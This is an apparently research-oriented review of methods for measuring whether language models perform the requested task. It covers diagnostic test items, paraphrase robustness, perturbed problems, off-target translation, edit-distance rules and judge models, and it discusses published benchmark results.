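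Without a gate, the penalty for doing the wrong task shrinks as the list of requirements grows. *LIFT* (2026) describes ComplexConstraints, a test with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt. If one of 40 equally weighted criteria specifies the operation, failing it lowers the score by 2.5 points out of 100. *TOWER* (2024) replaces the equal weights of InFoBench with weights based on a tree of requirements, which can make the operation count for more. But under a weighted average, a response that does the wrong task still gets some credit for meeting a length requirement.

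The evaluation of *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centric models, gives a score of zero to any response that is in the wrong language, incoherent or excessively repetitive, however many explicit requirements it meets. This gate would catch a model that replied in English to a request for Arabic, but not one that wrote a fluent complaint in Arabic when the user wanted a summary, because it doesn't check which task the model performed.

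The wording of the gate question matters as well. "Is the response a letter?" is a poor test of proofreading, since a model could return the original letter unchanged and pass. "Does the response correct errors in this letter without rewriting it?" is better, but a judge has to compare two texts to answer it. (Test instructions that change which answer is correct can avoid the need for a judge.)

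Some operations leave no trace in the response. As *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out, a word counter can check whether a text has fewer than 400 words, but the text doesn't show whether a model obeyed an order to read each file individually. A gate on the response can't check for such operations, so the researcher needs a record of the model's actions.

### Adherence across reworded prompts

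All the scores so far describe responses to one wording of each request. Dong and colleagues extended IFEval to test whether adherence survives changes to the prompt. For each of the 541 original prompts, a language model wrote nine variants:

- three rephrasings, which keep the task and its requirements
- three prompts with an extra requirement, which the scorer doesn't check
- three prompts with a changed requirement or a changed task

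Their measure, reliable@k, is the share of groups in which a model passes all *k* prompts. A model passes a prompt if it meets every checked requirement under the strict score. Reliable@k is ordinary accuracy when each group has one prompt, while using all ten requires the model to pass the original and its nine variants. The middle columns below each use four prompts per group, the original and three variants of one kind.

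| Model | Original only | With rephrasings | With extra requirements | With changed requirements or tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 had the highest score of the 46 models on all ten prompts, and Llama-3.3-70B had the highest of the open models. GPT-5's score fell 17.5 points, from 95.9% to 78.4%, but most of the variants behind this drop are not paraphrases. One example in the paper changes "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", which is a different and harder requirement. Where a requirement had no number or keyword to adjust, such as an instruction to return JSON, Dong and colleagues changed the task instead. Adding a requirement keeps the operation the same but changes the requested output.

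Only the rephrasings are meant to keep the requested task constant. They lowered GPT-5's score by 5.5 points, meaning that in 5.5% of groups it passed the original but failed at least one of three rephrasings. This is the figure to compare with other paraphrase studies.

Even the rephrasings may have changed the task. A second model, GPT-5-mini, screened the variants with the scoring code in its prompt, and in a trial it flagged 898 of 900 deliberately flawed ones. The stated criteria were that a prompt be clear, achievable and consistent with its scoring program. None requires comparing the variant with the original task, so a rewording that turned a blog post into a news report could have passed if it kept the word limit.

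Some of the loss could also occur without any rewording, as with other worst-case scores. Dong and colleagues ran each original prompt ten times with random sampling and counted how often all ten responses passed. The rate was 85.6% for Llama-3.3-70B and 71.0% for Qwen3-8B, the latter down from an ordinary accuracy of 87.6%. With ten different variants of each prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 58.8%. The variants were harder than repetition, but the difference of about 12 points isn't a clean estimate of their effect, because the main experiment always chose the most probable next word, which removes most of the randomness present in the repeated runs.

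Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't assess the tasks in the prompts. One original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. A model that answered this prompt and all its rephrasings with a 500-word ghost story would count as perfectly reliable. To detect task substitution, a researcher could keep only the rephrasings, check that each one asks for the same operation, and check that every response performs it before the program counts words. The ghost story would then fail the task check, while a 390-word blog post about sleep would fail only the word count.

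## Can test items be built so that the answer reveals the task?

With carefully chosen inputs, a researcher can sometimes tell which task a model performed from a single word or number, without using a judge model. A diagnostic item is a test item on which different tasks have different correct answers.

### Building a diagnostic item

Suppose the instruction is "Is the reviewer's opinion of the kettle positive or negative?", and the researcher suspects that the model sometimes judges the shop instead. In the first review below, "negative" is the right answer for both the kettle and the shop, so the model's answer doesn't show which one it judged. The second review is a better test because the two right answers differ.

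| Invented review | Opinion of the kettle | Opinion of the shop | Diagnostic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The kettle leaked from the first day, and the shop took three weeks to answer my email." | Negative | Negative | No |
| "The kettle boils fast and never drips, but the shop took three weeks to answer my email." | Positive | Negative | Yes |

If the model answers "negative" to the second review, it probably judged the shop. But it could also have judged the kettle and got it wrong. With only two labels, a researcher can't tell which from a single response, but can from many responses if they keep some non-diagnostic items for comparison.

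Say the model judges the kettle on 80% of items and the shop on 20%, and is right 90% of the time at either task. On non-diagnostic items it scores 90%, whichever task it does. On diagnostic items it gives the requested answer 74% of the time (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%). If *a* is the accuracy on non-diagnostic items, the researcher can work backwards:

on-task rate = (share of requested answers on diagnostic items − (1 − *a*)) ÷ (2*a* − 1)

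Here the formula gives (0.74 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or 80%, which is correct. It assumes the model is equally good at both tasks and on both kinds of item. If mixed reviews are harder to judge, the formula will underestimate the on-task rate.

Ordinary test sets may contain few diagnostic items. If only 5% of the reviews were mixed, this model would score 89.2% instead of 90%, and nobody would notice that it judges the shop a fifth of the time. (In the accuracy formula from earlier, its off-task responses would earn almost full credit.)

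Items distinguish tasks better when they allow more possible answers. With only two labels, three candidate tasks can't all have different answers. When the answer can be any number, a mistake is also less likely to match a rival task's answer. Numeric answers can still coincide, though. If a problem's answer is 2, doubling it and squaring it both give 4, and if the answer is 0, doubling it changes nothing.

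### Early tests with two possible tasks

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) state the principle formally in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Two rules, *h*₁ and *h*₂, each assign a label to any text *x*. The test set contains only texts for which *h*₁(*x*) ≠ *h*₂(*x*), so every label the model gives agrees with exactly one rule.

In one experiment, the prompt contained 16 labelled examples and no instruction. Positive film reviews were labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews were labelled 0, so the labels could stand for sentiment or for topic. The model's label for a positive restaurant review then shows which rule it picked up, because the answer is 1 for sentiment and 0 for topic. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, both long obsolete, strongly favoured sentiment.

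Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the less usual rule, such as one based on a text's length or final punctuation mark. Averaged over many pairs of rules, text-davinci-002's answers matched the less usual rule on 30.5% of items without an instruction and 54.7% with an instruction describing that rule. Such instructions made almost no difference to davinci, the version without instruction tuning.

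The 54.7% is hard to interpret because Si and colleagues always took the more probable of the two labels as the model's answer, so the shares for the two rules must add up to 100%. The model may have applied the requested rule to about half the items and the rival rule to the rest, or it may have been guessing. Non-diagnostic items would help distinguish these cases too, because a model that guesses gets half of them right, while one that competently applies either rule gets nearly all right.

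In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022), models could write any answer. Each sentence had two features. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. The instruction was to output X if the sentence contained a specified one of these features and Y otherwise. The two worked examples that followed were consistent with either feature, so only the instruction identified the task.

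Human participants got perfect scores on all but one of the six tasks. Among the models, only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close. In another version of the test, the instruction did not name the feature, and people and many models scored about 50%. Several models often answered with something other than X or Y, such as Z, and scored lower. If Tamkin and colleagues had taken the more probable of X and Y as the model's answer, as Si and colleagues did with their labels, those responses would have looked like ordinary guesses.

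The version that withholds the name is also a useful control. When the hidden feature was negation, as in "may not be in the film studio", people still scored 100%, evidently because they found negation the obvious thing to sort by. A right answer to a diagnostic item therefore shows which task somebody performed, but it doesn't prove that they performed it because of the instruction.

### Instructions that change the right answer

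A researcher can also keep the input the same and change the instruction so that a different answer becomes correct. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* does this with five Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The normal instruction was to choose the correct option in a multiple-choice question, name the sentiment of a text or give the answer to an arithmetic problem. The altered instruction was to choose an incorrect option, name the opposite sentiment or give twice the answer.

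The paper's main measure is the instruction-following failure rate:

failure rate = items with the normal answer under both instructions ÷ items with the normal answer under the normal instruction

"Normal answer" here means the correct answer to the original question, so the denominator is the number of items the model solved. The table gives results for RACE-Middle (reading comprehension with four options), Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) and MultiArith (180 arithmetic problems), averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

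| Model size | RACE-Middle: solved | RACE-Middle: failure rate | Rotten Tomatoes: failure rate | MultiArith: solved | MultiArith: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70.15% | 95.72% | 93.57% | 8.70% | 60.69% |
| 2B | 81.11% | 97.97% | 84.14% | 5.93% | 21.51% |
| 4B | 90.62% | 80.74% | 36.83% | 48.33% | 19.91% |
| 9B | 92.76% | 25.09% | 49.92% | 78.33% | 5.19% |
| 27B | 95.01% | 4.15% | 8.63% | 97.04% | 17.73% |

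On RACE-Middle, when the instruction asked for a wrong option, the smallest model still chose the correct one on nearly every question it could solve, while the largest almost never did. The models' normal scores are poor predictors of this failure, since the 4B model solved 90.62% of the questions and still had a failure rate of 80.74%.

MultiArith is the main exception. The 27B model solved many more problems than the 9B model, but its rate of failing to double the answer was more than three times as high (roughly 31 of the 175 problems it could solve, compared with 7 of 141). The 27B model's rate also varied a good deal between the three wordings.

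On a set of financial news sentences, however, wording had a very large effect. The 9B model's failure rate averaged 57.29% over the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47.46 points. Three percentages can only have that mean and spread if one is below 7% and another is above 84%, so the model almost always followed one wording of the request for the opposite sentiment and rarely followed another, though all three clearly asked for the same thing. A researcher who tried only one wording could have reported either that the model follows such instructions or that it ignores them.

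Restricting the measure to solved items also avoids mistaking classification errors for performing the wrong task when there are only two labels. If a model is asked for the opposite sentiment and mistakes a negative post for a positive one, it answers "negative", which is the true label. On a set of social media posts, the 27B model gave the true sentiment 9.99% of the time when asked for the opposite, but its failure rate on the posts it could classify was only 2.74%. Most of the other true answers were for posts it had misjudged.

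### When a wrong answer counts as compliance

The failure rate has a serious weakness because it counts only the normal answer as a failure and any other answer as compliance, whatever produced it.

A program that picks one of four options at random will pick the correct one 25% of the time. Under an instruction to avoid the correct option, it would therefore have a 25% failure rate and appear to follow the instruction on 75% of questions. The 9B model got almost exactly this result on RACE-Middle. It was surely not guessing under the normal instruction, when it got 92.76% right, but we can't tell from the failure rate whether it was deliberately avoiding the correct option under the altered instruction or had become confused.

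On arithmetic problems, a wrong answer can be mistaken for following the instruction to double the result. If the correct answer is 12 and the model replies 13, it has neither given the normal answer nor doubled it, but the reply still counts as following the instruction. The 2B model's 21.51% on MultiArith would suggest that it followed the instruction nearly four times out of five. However, it could solve only about 11 of the 180 problems, so many of its answers were probably neither the normal answer nor its double.

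The failure rate also misses many of the undoubled answers that weak models give. The 0.8B model gave the normal MultiArith answer to 14.81% of problems when told to double it, but to only 8.70% when simply asked for it. Roughly two thirds of its undoubled answers were therefore to problems it had got wrong under the normal instruction, and the failure rate excludes these.

For the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, the paper also restricts the answer to the listed labels. It compares the model's scores for A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest, even if a token outside the list scored higher. This avoids parser errors and treats both instructions alike but, like constrained decoding, it hides cases where the model would have refused or performed a different task.

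To tell which task a model performed, researchers can score the altered answer as well as the original one, and report all other responses as a third category. Suppose two models each solved the same 100 problems under the normal instruction, and a researcher now asks them for twice the answer.

| Invented results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 10 | 10 |
| Doubled answer | 85 | 30 |
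| Neither | 5 | 60 |
| Failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share that gave the requested answer | 85% | 30% |

Both have the same failure rate, although Model B did what the instruction asked on fewer than a third of the problems. Its 60 other responses may include doubling errors, refusals and answers to different tasks. Someone has to read them to tell which they are, but they are no longer counted as successes.

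This repair doesn't work for "select an incorrect option", because any of the three wrong options satisfies the instruction. A better instruction would be "Give the letter that comes after the correct one", with A following D. Each task then has exactly one right answer, and random choice would produce the requested letter only 25% of the time. When there are two sentiment labels, a third category is possible only if the model can respond freely, because otherwise every answer is either the true label or its opposite.

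*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) reports how often a model gives the target answer of 23/24, how often it gives 22/24, and how often it does anything else ("Other"). Claude Opus 5 missed the target in 35 of 48 calls under a "biology-favored" condition, and 34 of those misses were 22/24. Under a "biology-neutral" condition it missed only 10 times, but 9 of those misses were "Other". The two sets of misses evidently had different causes, which would not have been visible in a single success rate. "Other" still combines different answers with invalid output and timeouts, so it would be better to list these separately.

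### Predicting the errors in advance

In *KCIF*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) worked out beforehand which wrong answers each kind of mistake would produce. They took multiple-choice questions from five existing sets and added simple instructions, such as printing the answer's text in capitals, printing it backwards or adding one to it if it is a number. For many of these instructions, a program can look up a wrong response in two lists of the predicted wrong answers.

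The list of knowledge errors contains the wrong options, given as labels or text, and the results of correctly applying the instruction to a wrong option. The list of instruction-following errors contains labels given where the instruction asked for text, options left unchanged, and some mistakes specific to each instruction. In the invented example below, the question is "Which planet is closest to the Sun? A. Venus B. Mercury C. Mars", and the instruction is to print the text of the correct answer in capitals.

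| Response | Knowledge error | Instruction-following error |
|---|---|---|
| MERCURY | No | No |
| VENUS | Yes | No |
| B, or Mercury | No | Yes |
| A, or Venus | Yes | Yes |
| MERCRUY | Not on either list | Not on either list |

A response can be on both lists, so the two error rates can't be added. Some responses are on neither list. Murthy and colleagues could classify about 80% of errors automatically and suggest that the rest are probably the more severe failures to follow instructions. But an unclassified error can also be a slip in performing the requested task, as when a model tries to print "Mercury" backwards and swaps two letters. For Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama model they tested, nearly 48% of all responses to the text-manipulation instructions were unclassified errors, and we can't tell how many were slips like this without reading them.

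An instruction-following error isn't necessarily task substitution either. "Mercury" in ordinary letters answers the question, only in the wrong format.

Some models did worse after an even simpler change. In the baseline test, they had to print the label of the correct answer, such as B. When they had to print its text instead, Murthy and colleagues report that performance fell by about 20% on average, but their listed results for 18 models show a smaller drop, from about 62% to 54%, which is 8 percentage points or 13% of the starting score. The effect varied widely across models. GPT-4o lost 4 points, Qwen2.5-14B lost 20, and Qwen2.5-7B is listed as gaining 11.

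Printing a word is barely harder than printing its label, so ignorance of the answers can't explain such a drop. Common errors included printing the label anyway and reasoning at length without giving a final answer. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the size of the drop may be quite different now, but the procedure doesn't depend on which models are tested.

KCIF also contains instructions that shouldn't change the answer. If the correct option is a word, "add one if it is a number, otherwise print it as it is" has the same correct response as "print it". A model can ignore the extra instruction and still answer correctly, so a correct answer doesn't show which task it performed. Scores still fell by 5% to 20%. Ignoring the extra instruction would have left scores unchanged, so the models must have responded to it in some way that made their answers worse.

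### Answers to the original problem

Researchers can make items diagnostic by altering a well-known problem instead of the instruction. The rival task is then to solve the original problem, which may have appeared many times in the model's training data. If the two problems have different answers, a response that gives the original answer suggests that the model solved the original problem.

For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctoral students rewrote 279 difficult competition problems. They gave each problem a simple variant, which the original method still solves, and a hard variant, which needs another method even though the text barely changes. Every variant has a different answer from the original. Huang and colleagues then counted how many of a model's errors matched the original answer.

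| Model, on the hard variants | Errors | Errors that match the original answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 60 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 61 | 10 | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o | 169 | 14 | 8.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 171 | 13 | 7.6% |

One of the original problems seats ten people at a round table, chooses three at random, and asks for the probability that they sat in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three speak in a set order, and the first and second speakers must be neighbours, as must the second and third, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet required only that all three sit together and answered 1/12, so it solved the original problem.

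A matching answer can also arise by chance, especially if it is a small whole number. A sensible control is to count how often the errors match the answer to an unrelated problem.

Matching responses to the original problem's answer also misses many cases. Another hard variant asks for the smallest integer that satisfies an equation, where the original asked for all of them. The right answer is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini followed the old request and gave every solution to the new equation, 10 and 13. Matching misses these responses because the original equation was different and its answer was 5.

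Huang and colleagues read 20 error cases and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. These shares are well above the 15.0% and 7.6% found by matching, but they are very uncertain because there were so few cases. They also include a broader kind of error, in which the model applies a familiar method to a problem it no longer fits. A model that does this may still be attempting the right task, but badly.

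*ReverseMath* (2026) reverses problems so that they ask for a different quantity, and uses the term "answer anchoring" for cases where a model still gives the original answer. Models did this more often on older problem sets, such as MATH-500, than on newer ones, such as AIME2025. Exposure to the older problems in training could explain the difference, but the sets also differ in other ways.

One of its examples shows how misleading a final answer can be. The original answer was 20 and the new one is −1. The model correctly worked out −1, objected that a number of feet can't be negative, and produced a nonsensical calculation that ended in 20. Judged by its final answer, the model solved the original problem. Its working shows that it solved the new one and then talked itself out of the result. (The model had a point about negative feet, and an item with a more plausible answer would have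 been a fairer test.)

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, looked directly at the long working that reasoning models write out before they answer. They altered 84 maths problems and wrote 80 puzzles that resemble famous ones but have much simpler answers. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as only temporarily infertile, and returned the Fibonacci sequence.

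Jang and colleagues used a judge model to classify whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the changed condition. The table shows the puzzle results for three models that can run with or without long reasoning.

| Model | Registered the condition, no reasoning | Correct, no reasoning | Registered the condition, reasoning | Correct, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2% | 67.7% | 96.3% | 37.2% |
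| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1% | 65.9% | 94.1% | 65.6% |

With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B almost always registered the condition but still got most of the puzzles wrong. For this model at least, the errors usually arose after it had read the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well with reasoning on or off, so long reasoning doesn't always have this effect. The 80 puzzles are based on only ten ideas, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

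A reader could reasonably take an odd word in a famous puzzle for a typing error. Jang and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-32B was doing this by telling it that the problem contained no errors and that it must follow the instructions as given. Three versions of this hint raised its accuracy on altered problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, compared with 72.8% on the original problems. Treating the changes as typing errors may therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

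They also compared each paragraph of the model's working with written solutions to the original and altered problems, using a text-similarity score. Accuracy hardly fell until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution than to the altered one, so models can evidently begin solving the original problem and still recover. This score could reveal a drift towards the original problem even when the final answer matches neither solution, though two solutions on the same subject will share much of their vocabulary whichever problem they solve.

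### What diagnostic items can't cover

The researcher has to think of the rival tasks beforehand. The mixed kettle review separates judging the kettle from judging the shop. But if the model instead judges whether the email was polite, it will also answer "negative", and the researcher will conclude that it judged the shop. Free responses and a "neither" category help only when the unforeseen task produces an answer that none of the expected tasks would.

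Tasks that differ in scope often produce the same answer. A model that labels the review and then drafts an apology gives the same label as one that only labels it. Hidden operations, such as reading every file before answering, also often leave no trace in the answer unless the researcher plants a fact that would change it in one of the files.

Results on diagnostic items may not carry over to ordinary ones. Few users ask for the opposite of a text's sentiment, and a model that fails to follow such a request may still follow every reasonable rewording of a normal one. For a paraphrase experiment, it is better to keep the requested task fixed, reword the instruction, and choose inputs for which the requested task and its likely misreadings have different answers. The on-task rate on those inputs could still be lower than in everyday use, because the researcher chose them to be easy to confuse.

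Open-ended writing is the largest gap, because a request for a story, a letter or a summary has countless acceptable responses and so no single correct answer to compare between tasks. Researchers can sometimes plant a clue. For example, if the last paragraph of a report reverses its main finding, a summary that gives the old finding probably covers only the earlier paragraphs. In translation, the output language is a clue, and inputs that look like instructions can make a change of task especially easy to see. But each clue tests for only one suspected departure from the task. No planted fact will show whether a model rewrote a letter it was asked to proofread, so somebody has to compare the two texts.

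## How are responses classified by task type and scope?

People are slow at comparing every response with its instruction and input. Simple rules can do part of this work quickly, and judge models can do more of it.

Suppose a customer writes, "The kettle leeked from the first day, and the shop took three weeks to anser my email. Can I have a refund?" The message has two spelling mistakes, and the model is told, "Correct the spelling in this message". The table shows three invented responses. The last column gives the edit distance, which is the smallest number of words you need to add, delete or replace to turn the message into the response.

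| Response | Performed task | Length | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The kettle leaked from the first day, and the shop took three weeks to answer my email. Can I have a refund?" | Correcting | 22 words | 2 |
| "The kettle has leaked since day one, and the shop needed three weeks to reply. Could you refund me?" | Rewriting | 19 words | 14 |
| "Yes, a shop must usually refund a faulty kettle." | Answering | 9 words | 21 |

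### What simple rules can detect

Researchers can check a response with four kinds of rule, each of which sometimes raises a false alarm.

| Rule | What it can detect | Example of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Language identification | A response in the wrong language, or an untranslated copy | A correct German translation of a product label consists mostly of English brand names |
| Length ratio (response ÷ input) | An answer in place of a rewritten text, or long added commentary | The user asked for a much more concise version |
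| Edit distance | An unchanged copy, or a correction that became a rewrite | The message was so badly typed that correcting it changes most words |
| Coverage (share of the input's sentences with a counterpart in the response) | A response that deals with only part of the input | The response rewords a sentence so thoroughly that the program can't match it |

In the kettle example, language identification passes all three responses because they are all in English. The length ratio flags only the answer. Edit distance separates the correction from the rewrite and the answer, but it doesn't distinguish those two from each other, since their distances, 14 and 21, are both high. Coverage would distinguish them, because the rewrite has a counterpart for every sentence and the answer has none. The rules are more useful together, but they only flag responses for someone to check, and a response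 in the right language and of the right length can still perform the wrong task.

Machine translation researchers used one of these rules well before people gave language models written instructions. Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation*, trained translation models on about 55 million sentence pairs covering 100 languages. Every pair had English on one side, so the training data contained no translations from French into German. A marker in front of each sentence named the target language, but the models often produced output in the wrong language. One response copied the French sentence unchanged, and another mixed French with English, including the phrase "Member States have been".

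Researchers call output in the wrong language off-target translation, and Zhang and colleagues identified it as the main reason for poor scores on unseen language pairs. They ran a language identification program on the output and reported the results alongside BLEU. Further training on artificial examples of the unseen pairs roughly halved the share of off-target translations and raised BLEU by about 10 points. The low scores were therefore partly due to output in the wrong language, but it is uncertain how much, because the extra training may also have improved translations that were already in the right language.

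The two measures can also change by very different amounts. *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) changed how a model's vocabulary represents different languages. Across 90 translation tasks, the off-target rate fell from 29% to 8%, while BLEU rose by an average of 1.9 points.

### Correcting or rewriting

Edit distance is of little use for detecting when proofreading has turned into rewriting unless we know how many edits the text needed. The kettle message contains two misspelt words, so at least 12 of the 14 edits in the rewrite were unnecessary. A perfect correction of a message with 14 misspelt words could have the same edit distance.

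The test suggested earlier for proofreading, the share of edits that correct no error, avoids this problem. It measures how far the model exceeded the requested scope. The researcher can report it alongside the share of errors the model corrected, which measures how well it proofread. A model that corrects "leeked", misses "anser" and changes nothing else has proofread badly but stayed within scope.

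This distinction can be drawn only when the instruction is specific enough. "Correct the spelling" rules out replacing "from the first day" with "since day one", but "check this for grammar and clarity" doesn't, because a writer could reasonably think the replacement is clearer. Several studies use vaguer instructions like the second one, as does one of the test sets below. When an instruction asks for clarity, edits that improve clarity can't count as a change of task.

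### Why similarity between responses isn't enough

Another way to look for a change of task is to compare the responses to different paraphrases with one another. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, do this with a measure they call PBSS, for Prompt-Based Semantic Shift. An embedding model converts each response into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. For two responses with lists *a* and *b*, the measure is the cosine distance:

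distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) ÷ (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The measure is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Li and colleagues calculated it for pairs of responses on ten kinds of task, such as medical guidance and explanations of policies, and say it captures tone, structure and style rather than content. The average was 0.42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.65 for GPT-Neo-1.3B, both now obsolete.

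The distance therefore shows that the responses changed, but not whether the task did. The corrected kettle message and the rewritten one would probably be close together because they mean almost the same thing, although only one follows the instruction. Two stories written for the same instruction could be far apart if their characters and plots differ, although both are on task. A large average distance across many responses also doesn't show how many of them changed task.

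Some of the distance would appear even if the prompts were identical, especially since Li and colleagues ran the models partly at a temperature of 1.3, which makes output very random.

The paper's opening example of two prompts with the same intent is debatable. One asks for "a brief explanation" of an MRI scan for a junior physician, and the other asks the model to walk a medical trainee through the scan. The second omits the word "brief", so a model that writes more in response may simply be following the instruction.

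Embeddings can still help a researcher choose which responses to read. When Li and colleagues plotted all the responses, those from the same task mostly formed clusters, so a response far from its task's cluster is worth reading. But the ten tasks also differed in subject, which may partly explain the clusters. If three responses corrected, rewrote and answered the same customer message about a leaking kettle, they would be much harder to separate because they would all be about the kettle.

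### Inputs that are themselves questions or commands

The translation results from Hwang and colleagues in earlier sections come from a larger test set, DIM-Bench. It combines four instructions (rewrite, proofread, translate and change the style) with five kinds of input that are themselves questions or commands, with 100 cases for each of the 20 combinations, or 2,000 in all. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to check the grammar of a request for a JavaScript function that reformats dates, but it wrote the function instead.

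GPT-4o also judged the responses, answering two yes-or-no questions about each one. For translations, it answered a third question about whether the text was in the requested language. A response succeeded only if every answer was the desired one. The averages below cover all six models and all four instructions.

| Input | The judge's questions | Desired answers | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
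| Maths problem | Is it a maths problem? Does it contain extra information? | Yes, no | 73.8% |
| Request for code | Is it an instruction to generate code? Does it contain extra information? | Yes, no | 61.2% |
| Science question with options | Is it a multiple-choice question? Have any options gone? | Yes, no | 49.3% |
| Social situation with a question and options | Does it consist of a situation, a question or options? Have any options gone? | Yes, no | 20.8% |
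| Passage followed by a question | Does it consist of a passage and a question? Does it end with a question? | Yes, yes | 5.1% |

The questions depend on the kind of input and, except for translation, not on the instruction. The judge receives one question at a time with the response, plus the original input when the question requires it, but it doesn't see the instruction. This works well for detecting whether the model solved the problem or answered the question when it should have processed the text, but it can't show whether the model then performed the right operation. A maths problem returned word for word counts as a success even if the instruction was to rewrite it, and a complete rewrite counts as a success even if the instruction was to proofread.

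A response that did what the user wanted can also fail the questions. Two of the eight style instructions ask for an emotional and dramatic tone, and a dramatic version of a maths problem could easily add details. On maths problems, the six models averaged 57% for style changes and 86% for translation. Hwang and colleagues conclude that style changes leave models more open to distraction. They may be right, but the question about extra information probably accounts for some of the difference.

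The 5.1% for passages with a question is more reliable because a second method supports it. Rewriting, proofreading, translating or restyling a text shouldn't make it many times shorter, so Hwang and colleagues compared the lengths of inputs and outputs. The passages averaged between about 740 and 900 tokens, depending on the instruction, while most of the responses had fewer than 200. Hwang and colleagues also read the failed responses and confirmed that most tried to answer the question. They point out that the length check can identify likely failures but can't confirm that a response did the task. A very short response almost certainly didn't translate the whole passage, but a long one may not have translated it either.

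Their setup may have made this failure more common. Every model received the general instruction to "Output concisely without any separate explanation", and a short answer to the question follows that instruction much better than a full translation, which has to reproduce 900 tokens.

The average also combines surprisingly different results. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three OpenAI models, succeeded on about 19% of the passages, while the other five models averaged about 2%. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do much better or worse.

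In two follow-up experiments on translation, success depended strongly on the length of the passage and the position of the instruction. GPT-4o succeeded on 31% of passages of about 360 tokens but only 2% of those with about 3,000. Llama-3.1-70B's success rate on requests for code fell from 82% to 8% when the instruction came after the input instead of before it. Anyone comparing wordings of an instruction should therefore keep it in the same place.

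### Do larger models do worse?

Whole questions in a text are unusually likely to distract a model from its task, but many real documents contain smaller distractions, such as a note in a draft that says "revise this paragraph". Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) test how models handle these in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, using a set called DistractionIF. Each case has one main instruction, drawn from 13 tasks such as translating, polishing or extracting names and dates. The text to be processed contains three distracting requests, disguised as side remarks, to-do notes or leftovers from a web page. These might be requests for JSON output, a poem or an explanation suited to a child.

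A GPT-4o judge checks whether the model performed the main task, resisted each of the three distractions, and kept the format intact. A response passes only if it meets all five criteria. Unlike the judge in DIM-Bench, this one receives the whole prompt and a description of the hidden requests. For some of the models, Su and colleagues checked 200 of its judgments per model and found few disagreements.

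Su and colleagues found that the average pass rate of Qwen3 models without extended reasoning fell from 65.97% for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 37.6% for the largest, with 235 billion. They suggest that larger models read too much into a text and treat stray remarks as instructions.

This is good evidence about one family of models in one mode, but it doesn't show that larger models generally do worse. Leading commercial models, which are presumably large, generally did better. Reasoning at length before answering lowered the scores of Qwen3 models that use all their parameters for every token, which have up to about 32 billion parameters. It raised the scores of three Qwen3 models that use only some of their parameters for each token, including the largest model. Su and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effect of this design from that of size. The headline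 comparison has the same problem, because the smallest and largest models also differ in design.

They also offer an explanation based on probabilities. They measured how surprising failed responses by the 235-billion-parameter model and correct responses by Gemini 3 Pro were to Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The failed responses were more surprising to every model, but the ratio of failed to correct fell from 2.24 for the smallest model to 1.30 for the largest. This could mean that larger models treat distracted responses as more probable. But the failed responses came from a Qwen model and the correct ones didn't, so the ratio could also have fallen because larger Qwen models are better at predicting the 235-billion model's style, regardless of the response's content.

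A response passes a DistractionIF case only if it meets all five criteria, so the pass rate doesn't measure how often a model stayed on task. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 59% of cases. The distractions also differ in what they change. A model that follows a distracting request for JSON has changed the format, while one that turns a translation into Python code has changed the operation. Publishing results for each criterion separately, and grouping the distractions by what they change, would show how often the task itself changed.

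Some cases may not show which instruction the model followed, because Su and colleagues choose the distractions at random. One distraction asks for the whole output in English, which changes nothing if the main instruction is to translate the text into English. Their manual check, which corrected about 2% of the criteria, may have caught such cases, but excluding these combinations beforehand would be safer.

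### Four ways to question a judge

DIM-Bench and DistractionIF give their judges a list of requirements. Other designs have the judge choose the performed task from a list, grade how closely that task matches the requested one, or guess the instruction from the response. The table applies all four designs to the rewritten kettle message, "The kettle has leaked since day one, and the shop needed three weeks to reply. Could you refund me?" The requested task was to correct the spelling. The verdicts are invented but plausible.

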